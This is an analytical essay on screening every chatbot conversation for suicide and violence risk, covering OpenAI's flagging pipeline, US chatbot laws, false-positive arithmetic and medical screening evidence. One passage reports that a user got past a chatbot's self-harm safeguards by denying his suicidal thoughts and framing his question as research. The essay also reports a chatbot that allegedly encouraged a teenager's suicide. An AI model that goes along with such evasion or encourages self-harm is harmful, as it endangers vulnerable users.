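# The tradeoffs of screening every user conversation for risk

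## How always-on risk screening works

Always-on risk screening automatically checks every user's conversations for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, planned violence or abuse, without prior suspicion of that user. Several AI chatbot makers and some online platforms and schools use it, and some hospitals similarly ask every patient the same few questions about suicide. Targeted screening, the alternative, checks only people or situations already known to carry higher risk, such as patients who have recently attempted suicide. Supporters of always-on screening hope to find people in danger whom nobody else has noticed. Critics object to how many people the systems wrongly flag and to how being watched affects everyone else.

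### From a message to a flag

A user who types "I can't do this any more" to a chatbot may be stuck on a calculus assignment, about to quit a job, worn out from caring for a parent, or thinking about suicide. Clinicians also have difficulty telling these meanings apart. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that implicit signals, such as a remark about being a burden on others, are harder to detect than explicit statements of suicidal intent.

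OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the screening steps for ChatGPT, starting with automatic detection. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that score a text for a given kind of risk), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching (which compares content with digital fingerprints of known material) to check what users write and how they behave. Blocklists and hash-matching probably wouldn't flag the sentence, since it contains no forbidden term and matches no known file. A classifier would give it a score, presumably a middling one. If the score passes a set threshold, the system flags the message, the conversation or the account.

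The surrounding text probably matters more than any single sentence. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless on its own while a pattern across one long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something worse. The risk score should rise after three weeks of messages about hopelessness and fall if the user is in the middle of a calculus problem. Saltz and Leibowicz report, citing the companies' own disclosures, that chatbots' safeguards have tended to weaken in long conversations. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had strengthened ChatGPT on this point.

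Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time because, according to OpenAI, automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. If the calculus student was flagged at all, the case ends at this stage, after a stranger has read the chat.

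The next step depends on who is in danger. If the user then threatens a manager, and reviewers find that the user has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal. Only cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. It deliberately keeps the criteria flexible because a person planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date in the chat.

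If a message suggests a risk of suicide, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when both its software and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported self-harm cases to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not do so because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

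OpenAI's account describes the order of the steps but not how often each one goes wrong. It gives no thresholds, no count of flags and no share of flags that reviewers dismiss.

### The ladder of responses

The possible responses to a flag run from a line of text to a police officer at the door.

| Response | What it does to the user | Who learns of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line text in the chat | Shows a hotline number | Nobody |
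| A more cautious answer | Changes what the chatbot writes: a question, a refusal, a suggestion to seek help | Nobody |
| Human reading | Nothing, unless the reviewer acts | Company reviewers |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Brings in someone the user knows | Reviewers, and the contact in outline |
| Account ban | Ends access to the service | Company reviewers |
| Police referral | May lead to a visit or an investigation | Reviewers and police |

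Companies differ even in their mildest responses to risk. According to a February 2026 comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic ran a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggered a crisis banner in its chatbot, Claude. When a prompt scored high for self-harm, Google's Gemini directed users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. ChatGPT gave hotline numbers and offered "grounding" exercises, which turn a distressed person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch. Meta supplied a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm and let outside developers decide whether to switch it on.

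Unlike the other responses, a more cautious answer can reduce the ambiguity. Crisis hotlines use a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which trained members of the public ask directly whether a person is thinking of hurting themselves. A chatbot could respond to "I can't do this any more" with the same question, and the reply would often distinguish the calculus student from the person in crisis before any human had to read anything. One participant in Partnership on AI's consultations proposed roughly this role for chatbots. The method depends on an honest reply. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, during a period of active suicidal thoughts, got past a chatbot's safeguards by denying those thoughts and presenting his question as research.

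Privacy drops most when a human reads the conversation, because until then only software has processed the words. Notifying a parent takes the matter outside the company, although OpenAI shares only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety and does not hand over conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact. Where a ban belongs in this order is debatable. A ban discloses nothing to outsiders, but it can remove a person's only support, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in a moment of crisis may itself be a harm.

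The harm a mistake does therefore varies widely with the response it triggers. An unneeded hotline number briefly irritates the calculus student, while an unneeded police visit can be frightening or dangerous. A sensible designer would require much stronger evidence for a police visit than for a hotline number, which in practice means setting a separate threshold for each response.

### What the measures mean

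Several terms from medical testing describe how well a screen works. The base rate is the share of screened people or conversations that carry the risk. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the screen flags; the real cases it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the screen leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real cases. It affects reviewers most directly because it determines how many of the files they receive deserve attention.

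The system flags or acts on conversations that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also bothers more people who are fine. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are actually at risk, also depends on the base rate, which is how common that risk is in the group being screened. The same classifier can therefore have a high positive predictive value in a psychiatric clinic and a low one among all the users of a general chatbot.

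Much also depends on whether the company counts accounts or messages. If a user sends several hundred ordinary messages and one alarming one, counting accounts yields one real case, while counting messages yields one real case and several hundred non-cases.

The term "false positive" causes the most trouble, because people use it for three different failures.

Sometimes the classifier flags text that expresses no risk, such as a student's complaint about integrals. A reviewer who reads the conversation can usually recognize the error, so a company can estimate how often it happens by having people label a sample of flagged conversations.

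Sometimes the text does express suicidal thoughts, but the person is in no danger of acting on them. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that runs from self-harm without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning and attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, so reading the chat more carefully will not show where someone will end up. The primer quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. His estimate is a rule of thumb, not a study result. If it is right, a system that identified high-risk people perfectly would still be wrong about 96 or 97 of every hundred when judged by deaths alone. Many of those people still need help, and some of them may survive because they got it.

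A flag can be a true positive, correctly identifying a person in danger, and still lead to a response that does not help. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a referral such as "call 988" (the US crisis line) is no substitute for a safety plan, a document that patient and clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. They also cite research on "warm handoffs", in which a provider connects the patient directly to the next level of care. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, these worked significantly better than electronic referrals. A hotline number in a chat window is closer to an electronic referral than to a warm handoff. To detect this kind of failure, researchers have to compare outcomes for people who get the response with outcomes for similar people who do not.

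A company could truthfully report that nearly all its flagged messages express suicidal thoughts, even if few of the people who wrote them are close to an attempt and even fewer benefit from the banner. Any report of positive predictive value therefore needs to state what counted as a real case.

### The case for checking everyone

The best argument for screening every conversation is that people are often at risk without anyone suspecting it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. To get care, a person has to recognize the problem, tell someone, get a referral and find a service that is open and affordable, and people drop out at every stage. A program that screens only known patients starts after most of this dropout has happened. People talk to chatbots much earlier and at any hour, and up to one in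 eight US adolescents already use them for mental health support.

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot law in October 2026, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The boy had never told his parents that he meant to harm himself, but he had told the chatbot, which by Hochul's account encouraged him. If the adults around him saw no warning, there would have been no reason to include him in targeted screening. This case alone cannot show whether an alert would have saved him.

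Chatbot companies are also badly placed to do targeted screening. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behavior, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history. A company that wanted to watch only high-risk users would have to guess who they were from what it could infer about them, and the known risk groups include young people, men, LGBTQ+ people, veterans, and American Indian and Alaska Native communities. Closer monitoring of those groups would be profiling, however kind the motive. A universal screen applies one rule to everyone and reacts to what a person writes, not to who they seem to be. (One rule does not guarantee equal error rates, since a classifier may misread one group's slang more often than another's.)

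Timing is another reason to screen every conversation. If people can move toward crisis and back within a single conversation, a check at sign-up or once a year will miss most of the dangerous moments.

These arguments are most persuasive when the response to a flag is mild. If a flag leads to a hotline number or a gentle question, there seems to be little reason to exclude anyone from screening. The same arguments do not automatically justify having a stranger read the conversation or sending the police, because the harms are much greater.

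Screening every conversation has four kinds of drawbacks. When nearly all users are safe, even a small error rate produces many false positives, each of which subjects someone to a response they did not need. Reviewers, parents and police officers who receive many alarms that need no action may start to respond slowly or weakly, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. People who expect to trigger an alert may withhold the disclosures the system is meant to catch, just as some people in crisis avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization. Screening is also a form of surveillance that exposes the private conversations of people under no suspicion to company staff and anyone who later obtains the records.

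### What US law requires

United States law already requires, or soon will require, many chatbots to do basic risk screening. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, meaning roughly those built for ongoing, human-like conversation. All twelve require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force when they wrote, in September 2026. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have since passed further chatbot laws that add duties.

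The statutes differ in how explicitly they call for monitoring. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol that includes "detection of user expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator, the company that offers the chatbot, to have a published protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must also refer users to a crisis service when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. An operator can hardly do that without checking what every user writes, so the law in effect requires always-on screening, although it doesn't mention it.

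Some states go further. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to use evidence-based detection methods and to provide additional intervention, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs, according to Tobey and colleagues. Rhode Island's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026) extends the protocol to possible physical harm to others, but the required response is still a referral to a crisis service. Georgia and Washington include eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). None of the enacted laws on the August list in Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) is coded as requiring emergency reports to law enforcement, so these laws leave police referral to the companies.

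California's newer statute, Adam's Law, goes further. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is narrower. The duty arises only when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, and the operator must then take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless the notice would itself risk serious harm to the child. If it notifies a parent, it must tell the child. Or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline.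 An operator could therefore comply at that moment without telling any parent.

An operator must keep for at least three years any record that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, once the operator has notified a parent under this rule or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. If the operator knows of such a death or serious self-harm and has not already notified a parent, it must do so where practicable. These provisions take effect on July 1, 2027.

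California and Oregon will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued, with California's requirement starting in July 2027. The totals will count how often a hotline number appeared on a screen, but not how many recipients were in danger, how many called, or how many people in danger never saw the number. Nobody will therefore be able to calculate the screening's sensitivity or positive predictive value from them.

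## The arithmetic of screening for rare dangers

Three numbers determine what share of a screen's flags are correct: the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Companies seldom publish all three for a working system, so the easiest way to see how they interact is to assume values and count people.

If 0.15% of one million chatbot users are in danger, that is 1,500 people. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. If its specificity is 99%, it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct.

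Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result for a population of any size:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

PPV is the positive predictive value. The numerator is the share of all users who are in danger and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all users who are safe but get flagged.

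The theorem is easier to use with odds. Before any screening, the odds that a given user is in danger are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so the new odds are 90 to 666, which is again a 12% chance. A classifier that caught everyone in danger would raise the ratio only to 100, and 13% of its flags would be correct. Raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would multiply the ratio by ten. False flags would fall to about 999, and 57% of all flags would be correct.

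### Where the 0.15% comes from

The base rate in this example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's later post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls such cases rare but gives no newer figure.

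The estimate counts what people write, so the base rate for suicide attempts in the following week is presumably much lower. It also leaves out people who are in danger but never mention it.

False positives are a problem for measuring rare dangers as well as for screening for them. A tool with a 1% false-positive rate would have reported that about 1% of users were suicidal even if none were. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure is the share of users its tools flagged, their false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.15%. The rate could have been higher if OpenAI reached that figure by correcting a larger raw number. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, but it warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported figures. In a footnote, it acknowledges that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compares the task to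 testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on whether the company counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, 31% of flags on messages would be correct, compared with 57% of flags on users.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.15% rate applied to all of them, a screen with 99% specificity would flag 1.2 million people correctly every week and 9 million wrongly. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flagged person's file, the work would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. Companies are unlikely to employ that many, so they would have to raise the threshold and miss more people, or leave most flags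 to software.

### Rarer dangers and flattering tests

Some dangers are far rarer than suicidal language. Suppose one user in 100,000 is seriously planning to kill someone. A million users would include ten such people, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag nine of them. Even at 99.9% specificity, it would also flag about 1,000 other users, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.999%.

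A classifier can do very well in a test even if most of its flags are wrong in actual use. Researchers often evaluate on a sample in which half the examples are real cases. On such a sample, 99% of the flags from a screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity are correct. Among the million users, where real cases are much rarer, 12% of the same screen's flags are correct.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pools 53 studies and makes this criticism of research that tries to predict suicidal behavior, mostly from health records. One algorithm was tested on a sample of children in US emergency departments, 47% of whom were self-harm cases, and 90% of its flags were correct. Another was tested on the general population of South Korea, where 0.1% died by suicide, and 0.3% of its flags were correct. The South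 Korean algorithm was also less accurate, but the base rate accounts for most of the gap. At a base rate of 0.15%, only about 1.5% of the emergency-department algorithm's flags would be correct.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, about as good as the best of their pooled results, would perform in different groups. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Among people leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of its flags would correctly predict suicide and 66% would correctly predict further self-harm.

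These algorithms forecast events that may be a year or more away, which is harder than recognizing what someone is writing now. A likelihood ratio of 90 is therefore not absurd for a chat classifier, but only audits of working monitors can show whether any reach it.

Standards from clinics do not transfer well to chatbots either. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a review that set its targets for adequate accuracy at 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A screen that just met those targets would flag about half of the million chatbot users to find 1,200 people.

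### Errors over hundreds of conversations

A chatbot company that screens every conversation risks a mistake each time. Suppose its classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. A user who has 300 harmless conversations, less than a year of daily use, has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of never being flagged. The other 26% of such users would be flagged at least once. At a 1% error rate, 95% would be.

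This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one conversation doesn't make a false flag on the same user's next conversation more likely. But people keep returning to the same subjects. A crime novelist describes murders for months. A graduate student working on genocide asks about methods of killing for research. OpenAI lists fictional, historical, political and personal discussion among the ways people bring up violence with ChatGPT. Someone with chronic suicidal thoughts may write about them every evening for years without being close to an attempt. If a classifier wrongly flags one of these users once, it will probably do so again, because the user keeps writing similar things.

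Clustering changes who gets false flags but not the total number. At the 0.1% rate, a million safe users with 300 conversations each produce 300,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 259,000 people, nearly all of whom get one or two. If every error comes from the same 1% of users, those 10,000 people get 30 each on average. The real distribution is probably somewhere between these two. If that 1% accounted for half the false flags, they would get around 15 each, and about 15% of all users would get at least one.

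So the 26% figure probably overstates how many people a screen wrongly flags and understates the effect on people it repeatedly misreads. These people also face a problem when reviewers look at behavior over time, because thirty flags look like a pattern. If all thirty have the same innocent cause, they should count as only one piece of evidence.

Memory between conversations could make this worse by carrying one misreading into several later ones. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, which is good but leaves room for some wrong notes.

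People who are wrongly flagged by screening are sometimes still at higher risk than average. In breast screening, for example, *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* followed about 497,000 women and found that 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer over the next 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. Similarly, a user with chronic suicidal thoughts may be wrongly flagged as in immediate danger but still be at higher long-term risk than most people. That user may welcome a gentle offer of help even when an emergency response would be a mistake.

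Repetition also gives the classifier more chances to catch a real case. A screen that catches half of dangerous conversations would catch 88% of people who had three of them, if its misses were independent. They probably aren't independent, because someone who disguises a question as research, or who always writes in hints, is likely to slip past the classifier each time.

### Adding a second stage

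The usual remedy is to check the flags again before acting. Suppose reviewers read all 11,335 conversations flagged by the screen with 99% specificity, and that the reviewers' own sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. They would confirm 1,282 of the 1,350 true flags and wrongly confirm 499 of the 9,985 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

Reviewers with a specificity of 95% do so much better than software with a specificity of 99% because they start from a higher base rate. In the population they search, 12% are in danger, compared with 0.15% in the population the classifier searched.

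Reviewers miss 5% of the true cases that the classifier found, about 68 people. They also can't help the 150 people the classifier missed, because they never see those conversations. Review doesn't reduce intrusion either, since strangers still read the private conversations of 9,985 people who were in no danger.

The 95% figure is also generous. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Judging a reply is a different task from judging a person's risk, but not obviously a harder one. If reviewers had a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%, 29% of the flags they upheld would be correct, they would dismiss a quarter of the true cases they reviewed, and both figures would worsen if they tired.

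The more serious weakness is the assumption that the two stages make different mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the false flags come from text that misleads people as easily as software, such as a first-person short story with no sign that it is fiction. If reviewers confirm all of those and reject 95% of the rest, the share of confirmed flags that are correct drops from 72% to 47%. It drops to 20% if half the false flags are of this kind. If reviewers repeat all of the classifier's mistakes, review only causes delay and wrongly dismisses some real cases.

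A second stage of screening is valuable when it adds new information. A reviewer who sees only the flagged message is reassessing the same evidence, while one who reads the whole conversation may find that the user is outlining a novel. Asking the user directly could help more, provided the answer is honest. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first would probably make many of the same mistakes.

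For the rarest dangers, two stages may not be enough. If one user in 100,000 is planning to kill someone, the classifier has 99.9% specificity and the reviewers have 95%, then about nine true flags and 50 false ones per million users remain after review, so 15% are correct. A third, independent stage as accurate as the reviewers would raise that to 76%. OpenAI's deeper investigation before a police referral is roughly such a stage, although nobody outside the company can tell how independent its judgments are.

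### When a flag justifies a response

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does with the flag. Let b be the benefit of a response to someone who needs it, and h the harm of the same response to someone who doesn't, both on one scale and both compared with doing nothing. If a person is in danger with probability p, responding brings an expected benefit of p × b and an expected harm of (1 − p) × h. The response is worth making when the benefit is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the action threshold:

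$$p > \frac{h}{h + b}$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk of such a cancer, which implies that the doctor considers missing one nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

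Now suppose a company believes that showing a hotline number to one person who needs it is worth irritating 99 people who don't. Its threshold is 1%, and the screen with 99% specificity clears it easily, since 12% of its flags are correct. For a police visit, suppose that a needless visit does as much harm as a needed one does good. The threshold is then 50%, and the same screen fails badly. (For suicide risk at ChatGPT, the police visit is hypothetical.)

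Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and a co-author introduced in 2006, turns this comparison into a score for a whole screen, called the net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here n is the number of people screened and p_t is the action threshold. The last fraction sets how much of a true flag each false flag cancels, which is one ninety-ninth at a 1% threshold and a whole one at 50%. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing every test with the two simplest policies: intervening for nobody, which always scores zero, and intervening for everybody.

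| Policy, per million users | True flags | False flags | Share correct | Net benefit at 1% (hotline) | Net benefit at 50% (police) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with 99% specificity | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | +1,249 | −8,635 |
| Screen with 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | +1,340 | +351 |
| 99% screen, then human review | 1,282 | 499 | 72% | +1,277 | +783 |
| Respond to everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% | −8,586 | −997,000 |

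A score of +1,249 means that the screen is worth as much as one that found 1,249 people in danger and bothered nobody else.

Human review hardly helps when the response is a hotline message. It adds the equivalent of 28 people per million and requires strangers to read more than 11,000 conversations. When the response is a police visit, review turns a large loss into a gain, but the gain depends on how harmful a needless visit is. If a needless visit did three times as much harm as a needed one does good, more than 75% of flags would have to be correct for the visits to do more good than harm, and only 72% of reviewed flags are. This seems a good reason to let software trigger mild responses and reserve human reading for cases that might lead to severe ones.

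Responding to everyone scores badly in the table only because showing a message to a safe user does some harm. If the harm a hotline number did to a safe user were less than about 1/6,600 of the good it did a user in danger, a company would do better to show it to everyone all the time. A discreet permanent link might meet that condition, and it requires no screening.

### The dispute over low predictive values

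Suicide prediction researchers disagree about what to conclude from numbers like these. Spittal and colleagues judge the algorithms too inaccurate either to find cases or to decide who gets treatment. They would instead offer every patient treated in hospital for self-harm a needs assessment, treatment for risks that can be changed, and aftercare shown to work.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already objected to this style of argument. They argue that a predictive value can be judged high or low only in relation to a specific response. If the response does no harm to people who didn't need it and brings other benefits, a low value may be acceptable. Fazel helped develop one of the tools that critics had attacked, so he is not neutral, but the action threshold supports the point. He and Seyedsalehi also accept that many false positives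 could lead to alarm fatigue, and they knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model in practice improves patients' outcomes.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how often a flag must be correct for an intervention to be worth its cost. They simulated US adults with a primary care doctor and counted an intervention as worthwhile if it cost at most 150,000 dollars per year of life in full health. Follow-up phone calls, which cut suicide attempts by 17% and cost 96 dollars per patient, were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of flags correctly predicted an attempt. Cognitive behavioral therapy cut attempts by 53% but cost 1,088 dollars per patient, which raised the threshold to 1.7%. For predicting suicide deaths, the thresholds were 0.07% for phone calls and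 0.2% for therapy.

Those thresholds are low, and several existing models exceed them, but the gains are modest. A screen with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity would lower the yearly suicide rate from 15.3 per 100,000 to about 14.8 with phone calls, or 13.7 with therapy. The study's cost for a false positive includes appointments, treatment and the patient's time, but not fear, stigma or lost trust. Leaving those out is reasonable when the response is a phone call from the patient's own clinic, but not when it is a police visit, or perhaps even a message to a teenager's parents.

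### Disputed harms and benefits

The formulas need values for h and b that nobody has measured for chatbots. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the net-benefit formula back to Peirce, who weighed the "profit" of a correct prediction against the "loss" of a false one, and says that both are impossible to measure in most applications. Researchers usually try a range of thresholds instead. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses 5% to 50% for opioid misuse screening. Within that range, the chatbot screen with 99% specificity would do more good than harm only at thresholds below about 12%. People may still disagree about how bad a needless police visit is, but that changes whether the screen seems worthwhile only if their thresholds fall on opposite sides of 12%.

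The benefit depends on whether the response works. Suppose the 99-to-1 ratio for a hotline number assumes that the number helps everyone in danger who sees it. If it helps only one in twenty, b falls to about 5, the threshold rises from 1% to 17%, and the screen that easily met the old threshold falls short of the new one. If a response leaves even the people in danger worse off, b is negative and no level of accuracy can justify using that response.

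A company also needs accurate probabilities to compare with the threshold. The 12% is an average over all flagged users, some of whom are much more likely than others to be in danger, and a classifier's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of danger. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change the ranking of patients, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told that his risk was 4%. Developers have to check scores against outcomes, but a chatbot company rarely learns the outcome when the risk is suicide or violence.

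Being screened may itself be a harm, even for people who are never flagged. Decision-curve analysis can include this as "test harm", which is set by asking how many people one would subject to a perfect test to find one real case. At a base rate of 0.15%, a perfect screen has to read 667 people's conversations for each case it finds. Anyone who considers that too much surveillance for one case should reject always-on screening, however accurate it becomes. For the imperfect hotline screen, the corresponding figure is about 800.

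The people who stop talking because of screening are the hardest to count. Suppose that a third of the 1,500 users in danger learn that a flag may bring the police, and so don't mention their thoughts. The screen with 99% specificity now finds 900 people instead of 1,350, and the share of its flags that are correct falls from 12% to 8%. Its measured sensitivity stays at 90%, because a test set can't include conversations that never happened.

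## Medical trials and reviews of universal screening

Accuracy is only a small part of the standard for medical screening programs. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten criteria. Two concern the test, which has to suit the condition and be acceptable to the people who take it. Others require an accepted treatment for the people the test finds, enough clinical capacity to diagnose and treat them, agreement among doctors on whom to treat, and a reasonable cost compared with the rest of medical care. A program with an excellent test can still fail if it can't help the people it finds.

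Hospitals and clinics have tried universal screening for suicide risk and partner violence, and researchers have followed some of the patients afterward. Their studies are the closest available evidence on whether flagging people helps them.

### Who has to screen

The main national rule on suicide screening in US hospitals is targeted. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires screening with a validated tool from age 12. Its hospital rule took effect in July 2019 and covers behavioral health patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission’s new requirements for suicide prevention take effect July 1*. It does not cover a patient who comes in with a broken wrist. A new goal replaced the hospital rule in January 2026, as *Suicide Prevention Month* (Moura, 2025) had reported in advance. The new goals added no requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint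 Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

Some health systems screen every patient for suicide risk. MDedge's *Is It Time for Universal Suicide Screening?* listed the Veterans Health Administration and the Indian Health Service among them, and reported that California would make screening mandatory in 2025 for all acute care hospital patients aged 12 and older.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that evaluates preventive care, has not endorsed that step. Its current statements, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) and *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), both cover people with no diagnosed mental health condition and no recognized signs of depression or suicide risk. Only universal screening would reach these people.

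| Age | Screening for depression | Screening for suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or younger | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 12 to 18 | Recommended | Insufficient evidence |
| 19 or older | Recommended | Insufficient evidence |

"Insufficient evidence" means that the panel could not tell whether the benefits of screening exceed the harms. It leaves the decision to the clinician and is not advice against screening. The panel had reached the same conclusion about suicide risk in 2004 and again in USPSTF's *Suicide Risk in Adolescents, Adults and Older Adults* (2014).

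### Why the verdict on depression is different

Test accuracy explains little of the difference between the two verdicts. The PHQ-9, a common nine-question depression form, has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. If 7.8% of the people who completed it were depressed (the share of US adults who had a major depressive episode in 2019), only about a third of its positive results would be correct. Most of the suicide-risk tools the USPSTF reviewed for adults also exceeded 80% on both measures, although the panel found only three studies and no tool appeared in more than one of them.

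Depression screening is supported by evidence on how patients fare afterward. The panel found 17 trials with more than 18,000 participants. In the eight that could be pooled, the odds of being depressed about six months later were 40% lower in the screened groups. Most of the programs also included extra help with managing care, so this difference is not purely an effect of screening. Only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened control group. In the others, everyone took the test but only some patients' doctors saw the result.

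The panel found one trial of screening adults for suicide risk. It lasted two weeks and had 443 participants, all of whom had already screened positive for depression. Suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between the groups, and only one participant attempted suicide.

The treatment evidence is also weaker. In 2014 the panel could cite 11 trials of psychotherapy in adults, mostly people already known to be at high risk, in which treatment reduced suicide attempts by 32% on average. By 2023 it had a different pool of 12 trials with 14,573 participants, in which the odds of an attempt were only 6% lower with the intervention. The uncertainty range was from a 27% reduction to a 22% increase.

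The largest trial in the 2023 review enrolled 18,882 adults whose answer to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts suggested an elevated risk. Offering care management made no difference to the rate of suicide attempts, but offering a low-intensity online course in coping skills raised it by 29% (uncertainty range 2% to 64%). This is one trial, and the lower end of that range is close to no effect. It still suggests that a seemingly harmless response can hurt the people it is meant to help. A chatbot company might build something similar to the program tested, which picked people out by their answers on a form and then offered them online exercises.

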